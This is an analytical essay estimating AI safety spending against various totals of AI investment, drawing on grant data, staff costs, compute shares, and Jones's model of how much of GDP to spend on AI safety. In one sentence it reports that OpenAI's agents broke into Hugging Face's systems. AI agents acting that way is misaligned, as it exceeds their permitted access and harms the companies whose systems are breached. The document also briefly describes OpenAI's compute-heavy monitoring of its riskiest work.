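# Estimating AI Safety Spending as a Share of Total AI Investment

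## What is being compared, and how AI investment is totalled

The safety share of AI investment is an estimate of spending on reducing harm from advanced AI, divided by total AI investment over the same period. Campaigners, columnists and funders cite this fraction, or a looser version of it, because it is very small, which they take as a sign that safety is underfunded.

Recent comparisons of AI safety spending with other AI spending differ in what they measure. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of company staffing to argue that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. Two weeks later Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). According to the summary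 in Shortform's *#1079*, he cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's ratio of $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it safe. That ratio implies a safety share of 0.05%, which readers cannot check without knowing the two amounts behind it. Air Street Capital, in its *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), compares a year of spending by outside safety organisations with a day of combined spending by the leading laboratories, and finds the laboratories' figure larger.

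Some funders who call AI safety underfunded compare it with other philanthropic causes rather than with AI investment. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, does this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates is about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

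### What counts as safety

AI safety spending is money that goes into reducing harm from advanced AI, but people define it differently. A narrow definition covers only catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of a very capable system or a model helping someone make a pathogen. Coefficient Giving roughly means this by "worst-case risks from advanced AI". A broad definition adds fairness, everyday misuse such as fraud, and the safeguards that companies build into their products. Olson's complaint about AI includes plain errors and damage to mental health, so Olson would count a team that makes a chatbot gentler with distressed teenagers as safety staff, but a funder worried about extinction probably would not.

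Stephen McAleese's 2023 overview of AI safety funding, the main early estimate, provides only the numerator, safety spending, which others then divide by total AI investment. Calling the result a "share" is slightly inaccurate, because in most versions the numerator is not part of the denominator. For example, a foundation's grant to a research group is not included in what Amazon spends on buildings and chips.

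### What large technology companies build

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, a running online count, gives $376.1 billion for the same companies and year, based on the cash payments in their regulatory filings. The $34 billion gap probably comes from leases, since a company can include equipment on a long lease in its headline capex before paying much cash for it.

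Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported for Fortune at the end of October that Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures total $740 billion, nearly double the 2025 cash figure. The article's headline number, $828 billion, also includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. It is therefore not directly comparable with a 2025 total, which covers only four companies and counts money already spent rather than upper limits.

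These figures aren't a clean measure of AI investment, because companies don't separate AI from other data centres in their filings and Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) contains the most careful attempt to correct for this. The bank's economists start from the consensus forecast for the big US cloud companies, $794 billion in 2026, and subtract what those companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. Then they add spending by other listed companies with a stake in AI, important private companies and foreign companies, and subtract leases where they can. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the US.

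The estimate depends heavily on using 2022 as the baseline, because any growth in warehouses or ordinary cloud storage since then counts as AI. Joseph Briggs, who led the work, acknowledges that some of the assumptions are hard to verify. But two cross-checks, one based on the profits of companies exposed to the AI build-out and the other on government investment and trade data, also give totals near $1 trillion. The estimate is therefore a better total for 2026 than the sum of a few companies' spending plans.

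### What investors put in

Private AI investment is outside money that goes into privately held AI companies, mostly through venture capital and private equity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, with $285.9 billion of that in the US. AIAIAI.FYI, using the start-up database Crunchbase, gives a worldwide total of $211 billion. The totals presumably differ because the two sources use different criteria for which companies are AI companies and which deals count as funding.

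Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) lists what one series of investment totals leaves out: publicly traded companies, internal research, capital spending and government money. The series therefore excludes all of Google's and Meta's in-house AI work. It also excludes the $184 billion that Chinese state funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to an estimate cited by Stanford HAI, and the roughly $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI attributes to the US government over 2013–2024.

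In other ways the total is too broad. Only $143.2 billion of the $344.7 billion went to the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. The rest went to companies in fields such as medicine, finance and driverless cars. A start-up that sells safety tests to AI developers would probably fall in the first category, so its funding would count in the denominator. Stanford HAI also publishes a figure for all corporate AI investment, $581.7 billion, which adds mergers, minority stakes and share offerings. But when one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders and may not fund any chips or research.

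### What customers buy

Market researchers add up purchases, and their totals differ widely. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, put worldwide AI spending at $1.76 trillion in 2025 and forecast about $2.6 trillion for 2026. Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026), published a week earlier, gives $340 billion for 2025, about a fifth as much.

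Scope explains part of the gap. Gartner includes $976 billion of infrastructure (AI chips, servers, networks, rented cloud capacity and devices) and says that technology vendors and the big cloud companies have driven most AI spending so far. Oxford Economics covers AI spending within businesses' technology budgets. But even without infrastructure, Gartner's total is $789 billion, and the $436 billion it counts for AI services alone exceeds Oxford Economics' entire total.

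Oxford Economics starts from a larger market than Gartner does. If $340 billion is under 4% of business technology spending, as Oxford Economics reports, then that spending exceeds $8.5 trillion. A July forecast from Gartner (2026) puts all IT spending in 2025 at $5.58 trillion. So the two firms must also differ over how much of an ordinary purchase to label as AI. Gartner's AI total equals almost a third of its figure for all IT, which suggests that it applies the label very generously.

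Gartner may be counting the same hardware more than once. A chipmaker sells a processor to a server maker, a cloud company buys the server, and a customer rents time on it. Gartner lists processors, servers and rented capacity in one segment and does not say whether it removes the overlap. It puts spending on AI models at $15.5 billion, under 1% of the total, and spending on AI cybersecurity at $25.9 billion. Counting cybersecurity as safety spending would also greatly increase the numerator.

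### What one laboratory pays for computing

A much narrower total is a single laboratory's compute bill. Stanford HAI, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 bill at $16.3 billion and Anthropic's at $6.8 billion, largely for rented cloud capacity. Each bill covers inference, which is running models for customers, and R&D compute, which is used for research and for training models. R&D compute accounted for $8.3 billion at OpenAI and $4.1 billion at Anthropic. The bills are growing quickly. Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

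"Share" is the right word for the part of a laboratory's compute that goes to safety, because the laboratory's safety experiments run on computers it is already paying for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from the customers' part or from capability research, a question that capex totals don't help answer.

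Capex totals also combine research with everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $12.4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, equal to about 3% of the four big companies' cash capex. The comparison is rough because Google and Meta train models on their own machines and a chip bought in 2025 works for several years. Still, much of the new capacity serves people who use AI products or use the cloud for other purposes, so attributing all of it to "making AI more powerful" overstates the case.

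### Counting chips twice and years together

AIAIAI.FYI's running count of AI investment adds capex to private investment, giving $587 billion for 2025. This sum counts some spending twice. When an investor buys shares in a laboratory and the laboratory uses the cash to rent servers, the sum includes both the funding round and the cost of the servers, which the cloud company has already recorded as capex. Leases cause a similar problem within capex when one company buys hardware, another leases it, and both report it. Goldman Sachs warns that its own estimate may still include some of this duplication.

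Long-term commitments cause a different error when they are counted as one year's spending. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle runs for five years from 2027, so it averages $60 billion a year and adds nothing to 2025. Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), about a hundred times its compute expense for the first half of 2026. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, contrasts the push for safety with the more than $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend on scaling AI over five years, but gives no safety figure for comparison. Dividing one year of safety spending by the $7 trillion would make the share five times too small, because the yearly average is $1.4 trillion.

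### One billion dollars over each total

Suppose that AI safety spending in 2025 was $1 billion. This figure is invented but reasonable, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

| Total for 2025 | Amount | $1 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI spending, Gartner | $1,765 billion | 0.06% |
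| All corporate AI investment, Stanford HAI | $581.7 billion | 0.17% |
| Capex of four companies, Tom's Hardware | $410 billion | 0.24% |
| Cash capex of the same four, AIAIAI.FYI | $376.1 billion | 0.27% |
| Private AI investment, world, Stanford HAI | $344.7 billion | 0.29% |
| Business spending on AI, Oxford Economics | $340 billion | 0.29% |
| Private AI investment, US only, Stanford HAI | $285.9 billion | 0.35% |
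| Private AI funding, world, Crunchbase figure in AIAIAI.FYI | $211 billion | 0.47% |
| OpenAI's compute bill | $16.3 billion | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's compute bill | $6.8 billion | 14.7% |
| Anthropic's R&D compute | $4.1 billion | 24.4% |

Across the worldwide totals, the share varies by a factor of eight with safety spending held constant. Russell's ratio of 2,000 to 1 is close to the ratio based on Gartner's total (1,765 to 1) and far from the one based on Crunchbase's (211 to 1). The last three rows need more care because the billion dollars is spread over the whole field and is not part of Anthropic's bill. The 14.7% would be a real share only if Anthropic itself had spent the billion on safety compute.

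The choice of year affects the share about as much as the choice of total. For example, $1 billion is 0.14% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, half its share of their 2025 cash capex, and 0.10% of Goldman Sachs' worldwide estimate for 2026. Dividing 2025 safety spending by 2026 capex therefore gives half the share that dividing it by 2025 capex would.

Air Street Capital's one-day comparison depends just as much on which spending is counted. In 2025 the four companies' cash capex was about $1 billion a day, so the hypothetical $1 billion would match one day of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $63 million a day on compute, so the same $1 billion would have covered about 16 days of their compute bills.

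## Counting safety spending from grants, staff and compute

Companies report their capex but not what they spend on AI safety, so anyone who wants that figure has to estimate it. Some people add up grants. Others multiply the number of safety staff by the cost per employee, or put a price on the computing power that safety research uses. The estimates range from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion, partly because spending has grown and partly because each method counts money that the others miss.

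### Adding up grants

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) lists several of the first estimates of AI safety spending, all of which were small. The Center for Effective Altruism put the field's spending at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists, who try to give money where it will do the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million.

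McAleese posted a new estimate in July 2023 and last updated it in January 2025. It uses the narrow definition of safety, which excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. McAleese picked out the AI safety grants in the main funders' public databases and added them up by year.

Funders also give to each other, so adding up their grants would count some dollars twice. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). McAleese subtracts such grants from Open Philanthropy's total and counts the money only when the smaller fund passes it on.

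For 2023, this gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn), and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The last figure is partly a guess, because McAleese assumed that about two thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants went to AI safety. The total is about $80 million.

Grants are often recorded in one year and spent in others. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million in 2021 to cover five years, and the whole amount counts towards 2021. Spread evenly, it would be $2.2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant ($1.67 million) is more than six times its median grant ($257,000), so a few large awards can make recorded spending much higher in one year than in the next.

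The January 2025 update leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, received in 2021. This omission matters more than all of these adjustments, since the donation is about eight times what the three funds gave in 2023. It makes sense to exclude the donation from a count of spending, because money in a charity's reserves hasn't yet paid for any research, but a count of the money available to the field would have to include it.

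McAleese also lists smaller sources: about $32 million from AI companies' own safety teams, $11 million from academic research, about $2 million from individual donors, and two $10 million grant programmes, one from OpenAI and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Adding these to the three funds brings the 2023 total to about $145 million. That is a little high for the year, because the sponsors announced the two programmes only in October and December.

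### Universities and governments

The $11 million for academia consists of $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $1 million for everything else. McAleese's range for academic spending is $220,000 to $64 million, so the low central figure depends heavily on judgment.

Gavin Leech, a researcher, has argued that academia contributes much more. Universities do a lot of work on neighbouring topics, such as making models more transparent or more robust to unusual inputs. Leech discounts this work steeply, because most of it isn't aimed at very advanced AI, and still finds that academia's contribution is about as large as effective altruism's. If the same were true of 2023, academia would add about $80 million rather than $1 million.

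McAleese replies that most of the academic groups working directly on safety already get their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, so the grant records include them. That answers the worry about dedicated groups but not Leech's point about people who wouldn't call themselves safety researchers. Britain's public research funder, for example, announced about $150 million in 2022 for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one priority among many. If a tenth of that counted as safety, it would be nearly $4 million a year over a four-year doctorate, several times McAleese's figure for all of academia.

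Government institutes add to the total. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. McAleese mentions this money but leaves it out of the summary of funding sources. The £100 million exceeds what the three funds gave that year, but it was start-up funding for more than one year, and part of the taskforce's job was regulation and international coordination. Adding the National Science Foundation's programme to the grant records can count some money twice, because $5 million of its $20 million over two years came from Open Philanthropy.

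### What funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026

A summer 2026 bulletin on AI safety funders gives much larger figures. It has a row for each funder, with a "best guess" where the funder hasn't published a number.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Expected giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
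| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned range |
| Six smaller funders | under $30 million | at least $50 million | Mostly estimates |
| Sum of the rows | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion | |

The 2025 sum is nearly seven times what McAleese's three funds gave in 2023. Coefficient Giving's grants rose from $46 million to $400 million. The two smaller funds contributed almost none of the growth. Grants from one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, rose from $30 million to $35 million.

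Some of that jump may come from a change in what is counted. The $400 million is the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks generally, which include pandemics. But it omits any grants that Coefficient Giving hasn't made public.

The $1.8 billion figure is less reliable than the $550 million one because it is mostly a forecast. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had moved about $177 million by June, and the bulletin's compiler doubled that to estimate the full year. Giving may not continue at the same rate, especially if a few donors account for most of it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, and its programme for model safety also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. McAleese's definition would exclude part of the foundation's $250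 million. Without the foundation and Longview's projected second half, the 2026 total falls below $1.4 billion.

Overlaps between the rows matter less. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, and some funders give through Manifund, an online grants platform. The compiler doubts that such transfers change the overall figures much. That seems right for the smallest funders, since they make up only a few percent of the total. The bulletin covers mainly philanthropy, so spending by government institutes and on the companies' own research would have to be added.

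Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has produced a funding map that totals $2.9 billion. The map combines past grants with projections of future ones. The total may fairly represent the money around the movement, but dividing it by one year of AI investment would overstate the safety share.

### Costing the staff

Grant databases don't cover the safety teams inside AI companies. McAleese estimated each team's value as what it would cost as a separate nonprofit, multiplying the number of people by the typical salary and doubling the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices, computing and other costs. McAleese based the doubling on the tax returns of two research nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

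| Laboratory | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per employee | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The total is $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The team sizes are guesses, and for three of the four companies the upper guess is four times the lower one. Anthropic's cost per employee doesn't follow the doubling rule, which would make it $720,000 (twice $360,000).

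The range is probably too narrow as well. Adding up the low and high ends of the rows gives roughly $12–73 million. McAleese's range is narrower, presumably because high guesses for some companies offset low guesses for others in the model. But every row uses the same multiplier and the same definition of a safety researcher, so an error in either would skew all the rows in the same direction.

Compute is the weakest input. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026) reproduces a chart, based on Epoch AI's data, showing that compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's spending. Wages are therefore less than half, so an Anthropic team that used an average amount of compute would cost more than twice its salaries. One percent of Anthropic's $4.1 billion R&D compute bill for 2025 would exceed McAleese's estimate for all four laboratories. McAleese expected the estimate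 to be too low and called it conservative.

Counting publications avoids the guesswork about salaries. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over time, while OpenAI's rose. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site that Finke hadn't searched. Another objected that laboratories rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the count of total research omits most of what it should include. The second problem is worse because a more thorough search can't fix it.

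### Pricing the compute

A laboratory can count its own unpublished safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two figures may overlap because AI agents can run safety experiments.

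The 6% is a share of computing used, not of money spent. Converting it to dollars requires Anthropic's total compute spending and the share that goes to R&D. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The R&D share was about 60% in 2025 and may have changed since, so the table below also shows results for 30% and 70%. These results are illustrations, not estimates by Anthropic.

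| R&D as a share of all compute | Safety compute at the third quarter's annual rate | Safety compute, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 60% | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 70% | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |

The last column applies the same percentages to what Anthropic actually spent, $8.9 billion in the first half and $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Its figures are lower because they cover nine months and because spending rose so fast. The third quarter may also be a poor guide to a whole year because it included $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in Anthropic's long contracts, as the Chinese news site 钛媒体 reported in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If Anthropic replaced that capacity with cheaper contracts, the same amount of safety research would cost less.

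Both columns treat one week in July as typical. A large training run that started or stopped that week would have changed the denominator, even if the safety teams had carried on as before. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects the figures it published to shift if laboratories agree to slow down.

Still, $1.4 billion a year, even without salaries, would be more than twice what all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025. An estimate built only from grants could miss most of the money. How much it misses depends on whether Anthropic's "safety work" is the kind McAleese would count or also includes safeguards against everyday misuse of a product.

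A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading a model's outputs costs a month's salary but uses very little compute.

### Work that is both safety and capability

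*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider with access to the logs could check how many chips a job used and for how many hours, but would find it much harder to check whether the job was for safety. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data, which could help with both checks.

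*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job as R&D, external inference (for customers), internal inference (for their own staff) or monitoring. They would then divide R&D into capabilities research and other research. A safety experiment would count as non-capabilities R&D. A safety researcher's request to a model for coding help would probably count as internal inference, so a safety total taken from R&D alone would miss it.

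Capabilities research is hard to separate from other research. McAleese counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer, among OpenAI's contributions to safety. This method can make a model less likely to help with something dangerous. It also makes a chatbot much more useful to paying customers, so a company with no interest in safety would still have a reason to pay for it.

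One could count all such training as safety, none of it, or only what the company wouldn't have done for commercial reasons. The last rule is the most sensible if the aim is to measure extra effort, but it requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done. The choice can easily change the estimate by more than the original figure. If such training took a tenth of R&D compute, and Anthropic's 6% included none of it, counting it all would raise the safety share to 16%.

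### OpenAI's two 20% figures

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI introduced a system in August 2026 that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to safety. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add only 2% to the total.

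The overhead fits the definition of AI safety spending well enough, since its purpose is to stop advanced models from doing harm. But it grows with the amount of dangerous work, so a laboratory that doubled its riskiest work would double its monitoring bill and appear more committed to safety. Research that makes future models safer doesn't have this problem, so the two are better reported separately, as Dean and Larsen's categories would allow. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It may have lost a good deal of time as a result, but none of the methods above would count that loss.

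In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised amount of compute.

OpenAI promised a fifth of only the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that amount would be less than a fifth of its compute today. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, 20% of one year's spending is less than 1% of spending three years later.

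## Whether a small share shows that safety is underfunded

The safety share for 2026 varies enormously with the choice of fraction.

| Safety spending | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected philanthropy, $1.8 billion | Planned capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, up to $740 billion | 0.24% |
| Expected philanthropy, $1.8 billion | Worldwide AI spending, Gartner's forecast, $2.6 trillion | 0.07% |
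| Anthropic's safety compute, one week in July | Anthropic's R&D compute, same week | 6% |

The 6%, which EconoTimes reported from Anthropic's own estimate, is 25 times the capex share and nearly 90 times the share of Gartner's total. Errors in the grant data make much less difference. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and Longview's projected second half, the least certain parts of the philanthropic total, would lower the capex share only from 0.24% to 0.19%.

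Other reasonable fractions fall in between. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so capex is a loose measure of the cost of developing the most advanced models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the expected philanthropy equals 3.6% of that. In public research, the share depends on which topics count as safety. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, about 6% of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding goes to robustness (keeping models reliable on unusual inputs), and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness.

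To get from any of these numbers to the conclusion that safety needs more money, someone has to accept four claims:

1. The share really is small.
2. Spending on safety and spending on AI are similar enough to compare.
3. More money would reduce the risk.
4. Nobody else is going to provide that money.

Safety spending is a small share of capex on any plausible count. Philanthropic funding doesn't include the companies' own safety research, but if Anthropic's safety compute costs about $1.4 billion a year and OpenAI and Google each spend the same, total safety spending would still be $6 billion, or 0.8% of planned capex.

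The safety share is larger but less certain when measured against a laboratory's own research. Gan points out that Anthropic's 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic states in the registration statement for its stock market listing that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not keep the records needed for a firmer figure.

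### Chips cost more than researchers

A small share does not by itself show that safety is underfunded, because two activities can need very different amounts of money. A homeowner can spend enough on smoke alarms while spending only a tiny fraction of what the house costs. AI development needs a lot of money because chips are expensive. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses were about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute.

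Suppose a laboratory has 100 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers, who each cost $1 million a head. The capability researchers use $900 million of chips in total, and the safety researchers use $5 million. Safety would have 17% of the researchers but 2.4% of the spending, so it would look like a much lower priority if judged by spending alone than if judged by hiring.

But a low compute bill can also result from underfunding. Some safety experiments involve training large models or running many agents at once. A team that can't afford enough chips for these will study smaller models instead, and its work will then appear to need little money.

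A share is most informative if the amount of safety work needed grows with the amount of capability work. It may, because each new model can behave in ways that nobody has tested. That is a reason to compare safety spending with research spending rather than capex, since a data centre that runs last year's model for more customers probably creates less new safety work than a training run does.

### What the next dollar would do

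People who cite the safety share often have in mind the sensible rule of thumb that an extra dollar usually does more good where little has been spent. The first people to work on a problem tend to choose the most useful projects, which leaves less useful ones for later funders. Neglectedness (how few resources a problem already receives) is therefore a rough sign of a high marginal return, meaning that the next dollar would do a lot of good.

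However, the rule concerns the amount that people already spend, which can change while the share stays the same. Safety philanthropy has grown more than tenfold since 2023. If capex had grown as fast, the share would be the same as in 2023, even though funders would already have paid for many of the best projects.

Gan's model of a laboratory illustrates how quickly returns might fall. In its baseline, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half comes from the 5% of compute that the laboratory gives to safety. Raising that 5% to 10% increases total learning by only about a fifth, so the second five percentage points add roughly 40% as much as the first five. Gan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, but returns are likely to fall somewhat, particularly if safety organisations can't find enough good people to hire.

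More money could also do less than it seems to if some of it pays for work that makes models more capable as well as safer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The marginal return could still be high now, but we can't tell from the share whether it is.

### Who else might pay

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. That stake would be worth about $100 billion at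 the $2 trillion valuation investors had in mind in October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

Most of Berger's $40 billion a year could go to other causes, but if only 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion, more than all the AI safety philanthropy expected for 2026. A donor who believes this should worry less about total funding in 2030 than about work that can't wait until then.

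The new money would depend on the financial success of the companies that safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood with a $36 million grant. Stan warns that this kind of independent scrutiny is coming to depend on AI valuations. A fall in share prices could cut its funding even if the models had not become safer.

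Companies also have a financial reason to pay for safety, because harmful models lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. But they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. For the owners of a $2 trillion company, the same 1% risk means an expected loss of $20 billion in share value, 1/1,700 as much. The owners would also lose their own lives, but other people far outnumber them.

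Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers these externalities huge for AI laboratories and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose its market to one that doesn't. Industry insiders told Mills that the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

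Government money could fill the gap. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that philanthropy is too limited to do so. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. Publicly funded AI safety research might have a similar effect, but biotechnology firms can sell what they discover, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who aren't the AI companies' customers.

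Laboratories ignore most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a better argument for more safety spending than the small share is. This argument would still apply if they spent 20% of their budgets on safety, but it doesn't show how much they should spend.

### Jones's calculation

Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to calculate directly what fraction of GDP, written s, a society should spend each year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, assuming the society consumes the rest. The calculation doesn't use AI investment.

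At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if people consumed it. From this condition Jones derives a formula:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries 0.01, which is very pessimistic, since doubling all safety spending would then reduce a 1% risk to only about 0.993%. Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades, which is cautious, since AI researchers in a large survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10%. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the average American's $56,000 a year.

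Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. With US GDP at about $29 trillion, that is roughly $520 billion a year, nearly 300 times the philanthropy expected for 2026. The calculation also gives no weight to future generations.

The full model allows for diminishing returns and gives a much higher answer. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Any catastrophe comes after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

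| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes mostly from higher effectiveness. The elasticity at the baseline solution is 0.275, more than 27 times the elasticity in the rough calculation.

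Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%.

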